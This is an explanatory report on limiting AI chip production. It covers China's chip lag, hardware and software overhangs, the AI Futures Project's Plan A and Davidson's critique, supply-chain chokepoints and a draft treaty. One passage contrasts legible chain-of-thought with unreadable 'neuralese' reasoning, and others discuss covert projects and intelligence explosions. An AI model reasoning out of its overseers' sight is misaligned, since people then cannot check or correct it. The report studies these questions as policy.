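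These market shares are weak evidence of whether China has enough chips. Huawei's share would rise even if it made no more chips than before, because US rules and the Chinese government's push for self-reliance have both reduced Nvidia's sales. Huawei is also trying to make its chips easier to adopt. It aims for Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

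Memory is still a serious obstacle for China. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that Chinese memory companies had a record year in 2026, but that as of November none made high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping its own high-bandwidth memory without naming the supplier. Until China can make enough high-bandwidth memory, better processors will not close the gap.

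China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. By early 2025, engineers in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light. It had not made a working chip by the end of that year, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. Even if the project meets that target, mass production would come later, about a decade or more after the Dutch restriction began. The controls have therefore long delayed China's most advanced chips, but they also gave China a strong reason to develop the technology itself.

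### How Chinese AI stayed close

Chinese AI has fallen behind much less than Chinese chips have. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that China's best models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Export controls did not cause all of that lag, since Chinese developers were already behind when the main restrictions began.

Some Chinese AI developers could still buy good chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 US export rules. The H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication software to work around this. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and designed V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word or part of a word. Each training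 step therefore needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all the parameters would take.

The H800's performance was only mildly restricted, though, and the United States banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

Smuggling made the shortage less severe. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That would equal about 5 per cent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold that year, and it is not far below the Commerce Department's estimate of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025. Huawei also obtained processors from TSMC illegally. According to McGuire, TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, and outsiders don't know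 how many SMIC made. Some of Huawei's apparent manufacturing success may therefore have depended on processors made by a Taiwanese company.

Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls alone can't stop a restricted company from using chips through the cloud or combining many weaker ones, and can't detect chips that reach China through a third country. The US government has proposed rules on cloud computing, but controlling rented compute means watching what customers do, which is harder than inspecting a shipment.

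### Why restricting one country is different

China could also learn from developers who had more chips. US companies and universities have published many of the methods behind modern AI, so Chinese developers can use them without repeating the experiments. They can also distill American models. On the estimates discussed earlier, the compute needed to match an existing model falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. At those rates, a developer who waits seven months needs between about half and one-eleventh as much compute as the leader did. A developer with far fewer chips can therefore be only a fairly short time behind.

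China's seven-month lag is a poor guide to how long a worldwide limit on chips would delay advanced AI. It probably understates the effect of a similar shortage across the whole world, because developers would have no better-supplied leader to copy and nowhere to rent extra chips. If the leading developers slowed down, those following them would too.

However, a worldwide shortage would push the companies with the most researchers to look for efficient methods, which until now they have needed less than DeepSeek has. They would also start with far more chips than China had in 2022.

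The evidence on chipmaking applies better to a worldwide agreement to slow chip progress. China has spent heavily and has a large home market, but it has remained years behind without EUV machines, access to foreign fabs and enough high-bandwidth memory. A government that refused to join such an agreement would face many of the same obstacles, and it would have no newer foreign chips to smuggle in or study.

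## Would holding back chips make a later jump in AI faster?

AI might advance faster than usual once a limit on chips ended, but probably much less suddenly than after a pause in AI development that let chips keep improving. Developers would already have the extra chips when such a pause ended, whereas companies would still have to make them after a limit on chips, which could take years if the limit had also stopped them from building fabs.

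### What builds up under each policy

Critics of slowing AI often warn of an overhang, the gap between what AI can do under a restriction and what it could do soon after the restriction ends. The size of the gap depends on what governments restrict and what they allow to continue.

| What governments hold back | What keeps improving | What builds up | What developers need once the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
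| AI development | Chips | A hardware overhang: chips that nobody may use for more advanced AI | Permission |
| The supply of chips | Algorithms | A software overhang: algorithms that need more compute than anyone has | More chips |
| New fabs | Research on process nodes | Unused manufacturing knowledge | New fabs, then chips |

A hardware overhang is the most worrying kind of overhang because developers could use the accumulated chips on the day the pause ended. If governments banned more advanced AI for three years and the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, developers would have 27 times as much compute when the ban ended.

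One online critic of pauses estimated that a three-year pause would make the next large training run about 32,000 times larger. The critic assumed that chips and algorithms would each improve 64-fold and that spending would rise eightfold. The figure for chips is far too high. At the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, chip price-performance would rise only 3.3-fold in three years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and spending still rose eightfold, the training run would be about 700 times larger, which is still a very large jump.

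Holding back chips prevents most of this build-up, so the usual objection to pausing AI is a reason to include chips in the pause. But people could still think of better algorithms or better ways to make chips.

### Is a jump worse than steady progress?

Suppose AI needs ten equal steps to reach a dangerous level and normally takes one a year, which gives safety researchers a year to study each new generation. If governments stop progress for nine years and AI takes all ten steps in the tenth, it reaches that level on the same date, but researchers get only a few weeks with each generation.

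The example assumes that AI catches up completely. If it doesn't, the pause also delays advanced AI. Even a fairly fast catch-up may do little harm if the last few steps would have been quick anyway. If AI would have gone from roughly human ability to far beyond it in two years without a pause, then taking two years after a pause is no worse. The jump is worse only if it is faster than it would have been without the pause, and the extra speed matters most if researchers learn much more from advanced systems than from today's.

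Some people worried about AI risk used to conclude from the overhang argument that developers should advance as fast as possible. They thought the smartest AIs would then always need most of the world's hardware, so no breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason to move quickly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject the argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds where small changes have enormous effects, as they did between apes and humans. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, after which the same hardware could run a thousand cleverer AIs. They think there is plenty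 of room for such efficiency gains, since a data centre uses as much power as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

They also point out that finishing a training run frees the hardware it used. A thousand H100s that had just trained a model with 100 billion parameters could in theory use it to produce two million word-pieces a second, enough for several hundred thousand copies to write at the speed of human speech. Memory limits would reduce the number of copies in practice, but racing ahead clearly doesn't prevent a hardware overhang.

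Altman's company later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as evidence that the argument was an excuse. The argument could still be right even if it was an excuse, but their point about training greatly weakens it.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in other technologies and found no good example (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, 2023). A precedent would be a case in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a technology while an important input to it kept improving. If overhangs are common, such a technology should afterward return quickly to its old trend. Heninger checked several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries that mostly track costs and output, and one with 21 case studies of record performance.

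The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and despite a new record in 1947, large gains did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years. They fell slightly short of the old trend, and then progress paused again. Heninger thinks somebody might have built a jet car sooner if more money had been at stake, since even the most expensive record-breaking cars have cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars.

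The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, with a pause and then a rapid return to the trend, but the pause came from the technology itself. Engineers had to make three changes at once to reach the next generation of cable, whereas earlier generations had mostly needed one. Alcohol in the United States might be a better test, because Prohibition banned it from 1920 to 1933 while general manufacturing improved. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

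Most technologies never face a ban, so the several hundred graphs probably include far fewer real tests. The search is a good reason not to assume that AI would catch up completely, but it doesn't rule out a large jump.

Naval arms control is a possible counterexample. Treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 stopped Britain, the United States and Japan from starting to build almost any new battleships until the end of 1936, while engines and steel kept improving. Once the limits lapsed, all three countries built quickly. By early 1941 the United States had started ten battleships that it later finished. Japan's *Yamato* weighed about 64,000 tons, 50% more than the largest warship of 1920.

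Warships still didn't return to their old trend. The largest had grown from about 18,000 tons in 1906 to about 42,000 in 1920. At that rate, the largest would have reached roughly 150,000 tons by the end of 1941, when the *Yamato* entered service, though perhaps nobody would have wanted one that big. The approaching war also drove much of the burst of building.

The treaties had also weakened the industry. Britain had lost much of its capacity to make armour and had to buy some from Czechoslovakia. It began building the battleship *King George V* the day after the limits expired, but needed nearly four years to finish it. This suggests that if a limit on chips ended, rival governments might rush to rebuild but would still have to wait for the factories.

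### Would chips keep improving while AI stood still?

A hardware overhang requires chipmakers to keep investing while their customers can't build more advanced AI. Heninger doubted that chipmakers would do so. A ban on jet-powered record-breaking cars would hardly affect engine makers, because those cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. AI, however, is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPUs.

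A pause could also drive away investors and lead students to choose other careers. After it ended, investment might recover sooner than the workforce. And governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed a year later under strict guidelines, and some restrictions remain today.

However, Nvidia sold video game hardware long before the AI boom and still does. Customers would also want more chips to run existing models. If governments paused only the largest training runs, companies could keep improving their products, and new competitors might invest more because they could catch up with the leaders.

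The argument about lost demand has become stronger since 2023, because AI now uses nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. But halting only large training runs would leave most of that demand in place. Chips are also so scarce that demand could fall far before chipmakers had to cut production, and companies would probably finish the fabs they had started. A short, narrow pause would therefore leave a large hardware overhang unless governments also limited chips, while a long, complete halt would leave a smaller one.

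### How large could the other overhangs be?

Developers would still use most new algorithms at once during a limit on chips, because those algorithms would work on the chips they already have. AI would then improve during the limit instead of after it. Only algorithms that need more compute would go unused until the limit ended.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to language models helped more at larger scales. The transformer is one example. On Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, if governments had frozen compute in 2017 and later released six years of growth at once, the transformer would have multiplied the benefit of the added compute by another 4.6. That is nearly a year and a half of algorithmic progress, if efficiency normally triples each year.

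This may be too low, because some methods may work only at a larger scale. But researchers could test those methods only after the chips arrived, and the testing would take time.

Unused manufacturing knowledge is harder to measure. One reader who discussed Plan A with the AI Futures Project warned that if AI development stopped but chip research and fab construction continued, AI would advance much faster when the halt ended. The reader thought several more decades of Moore's law could make the whole halt harmful, and preferred reducing the number of chips and fabs and banning research on more efficient chips.

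Research alone would be much less dangerous if the fabs had not been built. Dally attributes only about a threefold increase in the speed of Nvidia's chips over 12 years to new process nodes. A decade of unused research on nodes might therefore speed up chips by a factor of about 2.5, or several times that if he understates what smaller transistors make possible. Chipmakers also learn a lot by producing wafers and finding out why some fail, as Intel had to with its 10-nanometre node. Laboratory research would therefore save some time, but chipmakers would still need years to build a fab and make it work well.

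### The dispute over Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, which is nearly the opposite of broad chip restraint. The plan slows algorithmic progress, partly by making companies publish their research, and lets compute grow. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in about 2030 to keep almost all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. They gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

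The project's members expect the agreement to break down eventually, so they would not go much slower. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives some precedents. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

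Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Plan A project, conceded in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the agreement failed, developers would resume the race with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute as before, so everything would happen faster. He therefore wants governments to destroy the data centres built after the agreement if it fails.

Tom Davidson thinks the growth could be much larger by the end. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood. His figures come from the project's own assumptions. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which comes to roughly 100-fold. It gains about another 100-fold by 2040, for a total of 10,000-fold. The project also estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about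 five times as fast:

speed-up = 5^(orders of magnitude of extra compute)

| When the deal fails | Extra compute | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | about 600-fold | about 14 hours |

The 2040 figure is very sensitive to the assumptions. The project estimates growth after 2033 at 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and Davidson uses the middle of that range. The ends give speed-ups of roughly 240-fold and 1,600-fold. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, the 2040 figure would be 16-fold, and the explosion would take about three weeks.

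Some steps also take time however many chips are available. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that extra compute can't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. Under Amdahl's law, used earlier for parallel computing, if just 1 per cent of the year consists of such waiting, a 600-fold speed-up falls to about 86-fold and the explosion takes four days. If 10 per cent does, it takes 37 days. That makes the 14-hour figure hard to believe, but governments could do little even in 37 days.

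Davidson sees two further problems. Plan A would create a software overhang, because companies would publish algorithms that regulators then judged too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could use them almost at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for a dangerous explosion would also grow during the 2030s. Each might fear that another would start first, which would give it a reason to cheat.

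How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast would add little to the risk. But if the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could make one possible and raise the risk a lot.

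### Would governments destroy the extra chips?

Plan A is meant to solve this problem by letting each side destroy the other's compute. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If one side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and bomb the cheater's data centres.

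Davidson doubts that a government would carry this out. Each side would lose its own data centres too, and the cheat might have copied its best models elsewhere. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy fabs and robot factories, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to loosen export controls, and expects far stronger opposition to destruction on this scale.

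China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Both also keep some older chips in storage, safe from attack, but the United States has about ten times as many. If both sides destroyed the rest, China's compute would fall from a little over half of America's to about a tenth.

### Should chips or algorithms grow first?

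Davidson leans towards first halting compute growth and fab construction while letting AI improve slowly through better software, which he argues is easier to reverse. If researchers found that they needed more compute to make AI safe, governments could allow more data centres, though these would take time to build. If governments instead let compute grow first and then lost confidence in the agreement, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and fabs, which people would strongly resist.

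One argument against Davidson's approach is that progress from extra compute may be safer. A developer with plenty of chips can make AI more capable by running a very large model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check. With fewer chips, the developer may have to use a smaller, more efficient model that reasons in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read. Davidson calls this a big deal, but replies that researchers will have to learn to make such systems safe eventually, and could start with help from less capable AI.

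Algorithms also leak more easily than chips. In the branch of the scenario where China runs a covert project, AI Futures Project members assume that the project has compute equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million in early 2029, and roughly half go to AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much research compute as the legitimate projects. If it could copy algorithms that tripled efficiency each year, it would have as much effective compute within five years as the legitimate projects had at the start (3^4.8 ≈ 200). If progress came from compute rather than algorithms, the covert project would learn much less from the others and fall further behind.

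Davidson would reduce leaks with better security, algorithms that work well only on large numbers of chips, and software designed to run badly on the hardware a covert project is likely to have. These measures might help, but they could be hard to combine with published research, which Plan A relies on to let outsiders check what companies are doing.

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and suspects the project isn't either. His case for limiting chips first seems stronger at the start of an agreement, when governments know least about whether it will last. It weakens if governments can't find hidden chips or keep important algorithms secret.

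Even if Davidson is right, his argument only partly supports broad chip restraint. He would limit chips as part of a deal that also kept software progress slow. A limit on chips alone would leave companies free to attempt an intelligence explosion with the chips they had, though the explosion would be slower than with a larger stock.

Another reader of Davidson's essay thinks today's AI learns new skills too slowly to cause a fast explosion any time soon. This reader sees the main danger as spending on today's AI building up a large stock of chips that a better AI design could later use. If so, limiting chips would be worthwhile even if current methods never led to advanced AI.

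### How quickly could chipmakers catch up?

The same delays that make limits on fabs slow to take effect would also make them slow to undo. These rough estimates use the construction times given earlier, except for the last row, which is a guess by a reader who proposed to the AI Futures Project that governments dismantle the supply chain:

| What the limit did | What would have to happen next | Approximate wait for extra chips |
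|---|---|---|
| Capped AI chips while fabs made other products | Fabs switch to AI chips | Several months to 2 years |
| Banned new fabs | Companies build them and start production | 2.5 to 5 years |
| Also stopped production of lithography machines | Their makers rehire staff and find suppliers, then companies build fabs | 5 years or more |
| Destroyed the fabs and lithography machines and dispersed their engineers | The industry starts again | 10 to 20 years |

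A cap on AI chips alone would be the easiest to undo, because fabs could switch from making phone and laptop chips to making AI chips. Shortages of memory and packaging would slow the switch at first.

The guess that a dismantled chip industry would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild is plausible, since China will probably need a decade or more just to build its own equivalents of the EUV machines it can't buy. A country that had made the machines before would know more, but it would also have to replace many specialist suppliers at once.

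The first new chips would not bring the industry back to its old trend, because the trend would have kept rising in the meantime. If a limit stops all growth in the compute that chipmakers produce each year, the time they need to catch up after the first new fabs open is:

years to catch up = g × (T + L) ÷ (c − g)

Here T is how long the limit lasted and L is the wait for new fabs, both in years. g is the normal growth rate and c is the growth rate during the catch-up, both in orders of magnitude a year. Suppose the limit lasts five years and new fabs take three. Production of AI compute has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. If it grew sixfold a year once the fabs opened, as it did in 2023, catching up would take more than eight years from then.

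Sixfold growth is generous, because in 2023 chipmakers could give AI a larger share of their existing capacity instead of building more. Larger projects also take longer to organise. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the product. Investors would probably also want to see some returns before paying hundreds of billions of dollars for the next step.

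Even if compute grew sixfold a year, AI would speed up much less than in Davidson's example. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would grow by about 1.26 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.88 before the limit. Progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, plus any gains from algorithms that had needed more compute. The increase could be larger if AI had become good enough to speed up AI research.

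Companies that knew when the limit would end could shorten the wait by putting up fab buildings, ordering machines or storing finished wafers in advance, so a ban on new fabs would have to cover these preparations too. Advanced robots could also make construction much faster. Davidson expects robots to rebuild fabs quickly under Plan A, because they would already be doing much of the physical work.

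Until the new chips arrived, developers would have only the chips already installed. A long enough limit might have reduced that stock, because chips fail with age and governments could buy some back and destroy them. If Plan A's estimate also holds in reverse, an intelligence explosion with a tenth of today's compute would take five years instead of one, though better algorithms found in the meantime would shorten that time.

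## Could governments restrain chip making?

A handful of governments could stop most advanced chip production if they acted together, because nearly every essential company is under the authority of one of them. Getting them to agree would be much harder. Most are paying for new factories, and their current laws mainly control who may buy chips and chipmaking machines rather than how many chips a company may make. Even a complete halt would leave tens of millions of AI chips in use, and inspectors might never find some of them.

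### Who controls each stage?

An EUV machine guides its light with mirrors because a glass lens would absorb it. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and probably nobody else can, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*. ASML builds the mirrors into its machines, chipmakers use them to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and packaging companies join the finished processors to memory.

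| Stage | Leading companies and shares | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss, 100% | Germany |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands, United States |
| Blank silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany |
| Light-sensitive coatings | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan |
| Chipmaking for other companies | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China |
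| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei | United States, China |

The chipmaking shares are for revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, but its share here is lower because the figures include older kinds.

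The memory shares are for the same quarter and add up to 101 per cent because of rounding (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter sales of high-bandwidth memory at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). Which company leads hardly matters to a government trying to limit supply, because both are South Korean.

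The United States can also restrict companies outside its borders. Its export rules cover some foreign products made with American technology, and the light sources in ASML's EUV machines come from an American subsidiary.

### Why do so few companies make advanced chips?

Each new node costs more than the last, and companies keep dropping out. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, 20 companies could make chips at the 130-nanometre node, but only five reached the 22- and 20-nanometre nodes. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete at the leading edge. Even Intel stopped work on one new fab in 2014 after spending about $1 billion. Cheap labour helps newcomers little, because wages were already less than a tenth of costs in the most modern American fabs of the early 2000s.

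Experience also protects the leaders. In many industries, the cost of making something falls by a steady percentage each time a company's total past output doubles. Suppose that percentage is 20 for chips:

cost per chip = starting cost × 0.8^(number of doublings)

If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost per chip by 20 per cent, a company that has made 16 times as many chips as a newcomer has costs about 41 per cent of the newcomer's (0.8^4). The newcomer can't easily buy this advantage, because much of it consists of knowing why wafers fail.

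These advantages support Branwen's view that small factories would be too expensive to replace large ones, at least for companies that have to make a profit. A government that wants chips for military reasons may be willing to pay several times as much.

### Which legal tools exist?

| Tool | What exists today | What broad chip restraint would need |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Dutch, Japanese and US controls on chipmaking machines | Refusals to allies as well as rivals |
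| Permits for fabs | Planning and environmental approval | A legal ground for refusing a fab because of what it would make |
| Output quotas | None for chips | New national laws, probably under a treaty |
| Taxes | General business taxes and some tariffs | A tax on wafers or chips |
| Withdrawal of subsidies | Grants and tax credits that governments could end | Repeal, or no renewal |
| Buyouts | Powers to buy private property with compensation | A very large budget |

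Export licences are the most developed of these tools. Dutch controls on EUV machines apply when a machine leaves the European Union, so officials could in principle refuse a Taiwanese or American buyer too. But they justify the controls on security grounds and would need a new justification for refusing everyone. Licences can also cover servicing. EUV machines need frequent maintenance and spare parts, so banning both would gradually cut output at existing fabs. ASML's machines can reportedly be switched off remotely, a precaution mainly against an invasion of Taiwan.

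No government currently caps chip output, but Japan came close in 1987. Its trade ministry pressed the country's chipmakers to produce less memory after the United States accused them of selling it too cheaply. Prices rose, and Samsung, then a newcomer, benefited. Chipmakers could not legally arrange such a cut among themselves. Samsung and several competitors later pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices.

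Chipmakers might welcome a government-imposed quota, because a cap on output could keep prices high for years. World revenue from DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, rose by 24.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $192.6 billion, largely because buyers were competing for scarce supply (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). A ban on better lithography would offer chipmakers no such reward, and would cost ASML much of its future business.

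A tax on wafers would have to be enormous to hold back AI. TSMC reportedly charges about $20,000 for a wafer on its 3-nanometre process, enough for about 60 of the largest AI dies or 600 phone processors. A tax that doubled that price would add about $670 to an accelerator with two dies, or roughly 2 per cent if it sells for $30,000. It would add about $33 to a phone processor, nearly doubling the cost of making it. Phone makers would cut their orders first, and AI companies could take over the freed capacity.

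Buyouts would avoid some of the legal fights, and Krueger's plan depends on them. A fund backed by the Japanese state bought JSR, a company in the chip supply chain, in 2024, though its aim was to strengthen the industry. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $355 billion on AI chips from 2023 to 2025. Governments would have to pay roughly that much to refund the owners. They would have to pay more to cover chips sold in 2026 and to buy the chipmakers, of which TSMC alone is worth more than a trillion dollars.

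### Governments are paying for more chips

Current government policy mostly promotes chip making. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories. In 2025 Congress raised a tax credit for building and equipping them from 25 to 35 per cent, and the government bought about a tenth of Intel. China started a third national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Japan has promised more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion, for chips and AI by 2030. The European Union's Chips Act aims for €43 billion of public and private investment.

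Ending this support is the easiest step legally. The American tax credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, unless Congress extends it. For a $20 billion fab, the credit is worth up to $7 billion, so losing it could raise the owner's cost by about half, from $13 billion to $20 billion.

As long as AI demand stays this high, withdrawing subsidies would probably affect where companies build fabs more than whether they build them. TSMC began 2026 planning to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, more than the whole American grant programme. Europe's experience suggests that customers matter more than grants. ASML said it sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026 and asked the European Union to help create demand for chips (Shilov, 2026).

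### Who would have to agree?

The Dutch government could cut off the supply of new EUV machines on its own, and Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips. Neither is likely to act alone. ASML is the most valuable listed company in the Netherlands, and Taiwan counts on its chip industry to give other countries a reason to defend it. The United States would also put intense pressure on either government to reverse the decision.

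The United States has more influence, but its allies resist even demands that are narrower than a worldwide limit on chip making. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Nearly a third of ASML's revenue came from China in 2025, and a worldwide limit would threaten the rest too.

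The Dutch do cooperate when they expect to gain from it. In June 2026 they joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, the same week they lobbied against the export bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The alliance gives the main chipmaking countries a place to negotiate, but its purpose is to make supply more secure.

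A limit that China didn't join would last for some years before Chinese production caught up. Huawei makes roughly 1 per cent as much AI computing power a year as Nvidia. If the United States and its allies held their output steady, Huawei would need nearly seven years to match them by doubling its output every year, or about four by tripling it. Both rates would be hard to sustain without EUV machines. China is much closer behind in AI development, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months if it paused development alone.

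The limit would help Chinese companies catch up. Higher prices elsewhere would bring them customers, as Japan's cuts did for Samsung, and they would gain experience from each extra wafer, while the leaders gained little. SMIC's revenue already grew by 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales to China only makes Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but China's secret EUV project supports his argument.

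Including China would solve this problem, but China and the United States would probably want different limits. If everyone stopped developing new process nodes, Chinese companies could catch up, which would suit Beijing much better than Washington. If everyone capped output at today's levels, China would be stuck with a tiny share of the world's AI chips, which Washington would prefer. Negotiators could combine the two, perhaps by letting China's output rise while everyone's technology stood still, but they would have to agree on a ratio between the countries' output. The naval treaties of the 1920s allowed Japan three battleships for every five American ones, and resentment of that ratio helped to end them.

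### Could a country build a secret fab?

A chip factory, or fab, would be hard to hide. *Slowing Moore’s Law* describes one Intel fab that took about 10.5 million hours of labour to build, the work of more than 5,000 people for a year. Construction required 21,000 tons of structural steel and a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads. Another fab drew 55 to 65 megawatts of power. Satellites can detect construction on this scale, and suppliers would notice the orders.

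Outsiders have much more trouble seeing what happens inside. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed China's EUV prototype in December 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, and engineers had finished it early that year, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. The wider effort involves thousands of people, according to Asia Times (2025). Intelligence agencies may have known about the prototype sooner, but the public did not learn of it for most of a year.

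Even the US government seems unsure what equipment China has. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that one of their EUV machines might be running there. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). If two such well-informed parties can disagree about whether China has a machine the size of a bus, treaty inspectors would need access to the factories themselves.

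A cheater might not need a secret fab. McGuire's estimate of the wafers Huawei would need implies about 18 of its best chips per wafer, so 100,000 chips would take about 5,500 wafers. A large commercial fab can process that many within a week. A pilot line making 500 wafers a month would need 11 months, and its owner could describe it as a research project or a factory for car chips. Inspectors would therefore have to count wafers at legal fabs as well as look for illegal ones.

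The chips would also need memory and packaging, which gives inspectors more chances to notice them. High-bandwidth memory is probably the best place to look, because three companies make nearly all of it and few products besides AI chips use it. That advantage will shrink as Chinese companies learn to make this memory themselves.

### What would MIRI's agreement do?

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft treaty on these questions. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council, each with a veto, and a technical body would do the inspections. Articles VI and VIII cover making and designing new chips, and other articles limit AI training and put existing chips under monitoring.

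Under Article VI, inspectors would track AI chips from the fab through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a registered data centre. They would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring became possible. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand slightly for approved uses. The limit would be meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, then leaving the agreement and racing to superintelligence.

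Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, member countries could sell AI chips to one another fairly freely, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the consent of both the United States and China. The rules for equipment are stricter because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

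Article VIII restricts research on better ways to make "AI-relevant chips" and on designs for faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. The draft's production limits exclude ordinary chips, but its research restrictions could still affect them because TSMC uses the same processes for AI chips and phone processors. A ban on better processes for AI would probably stop progress in phones and laptops too.

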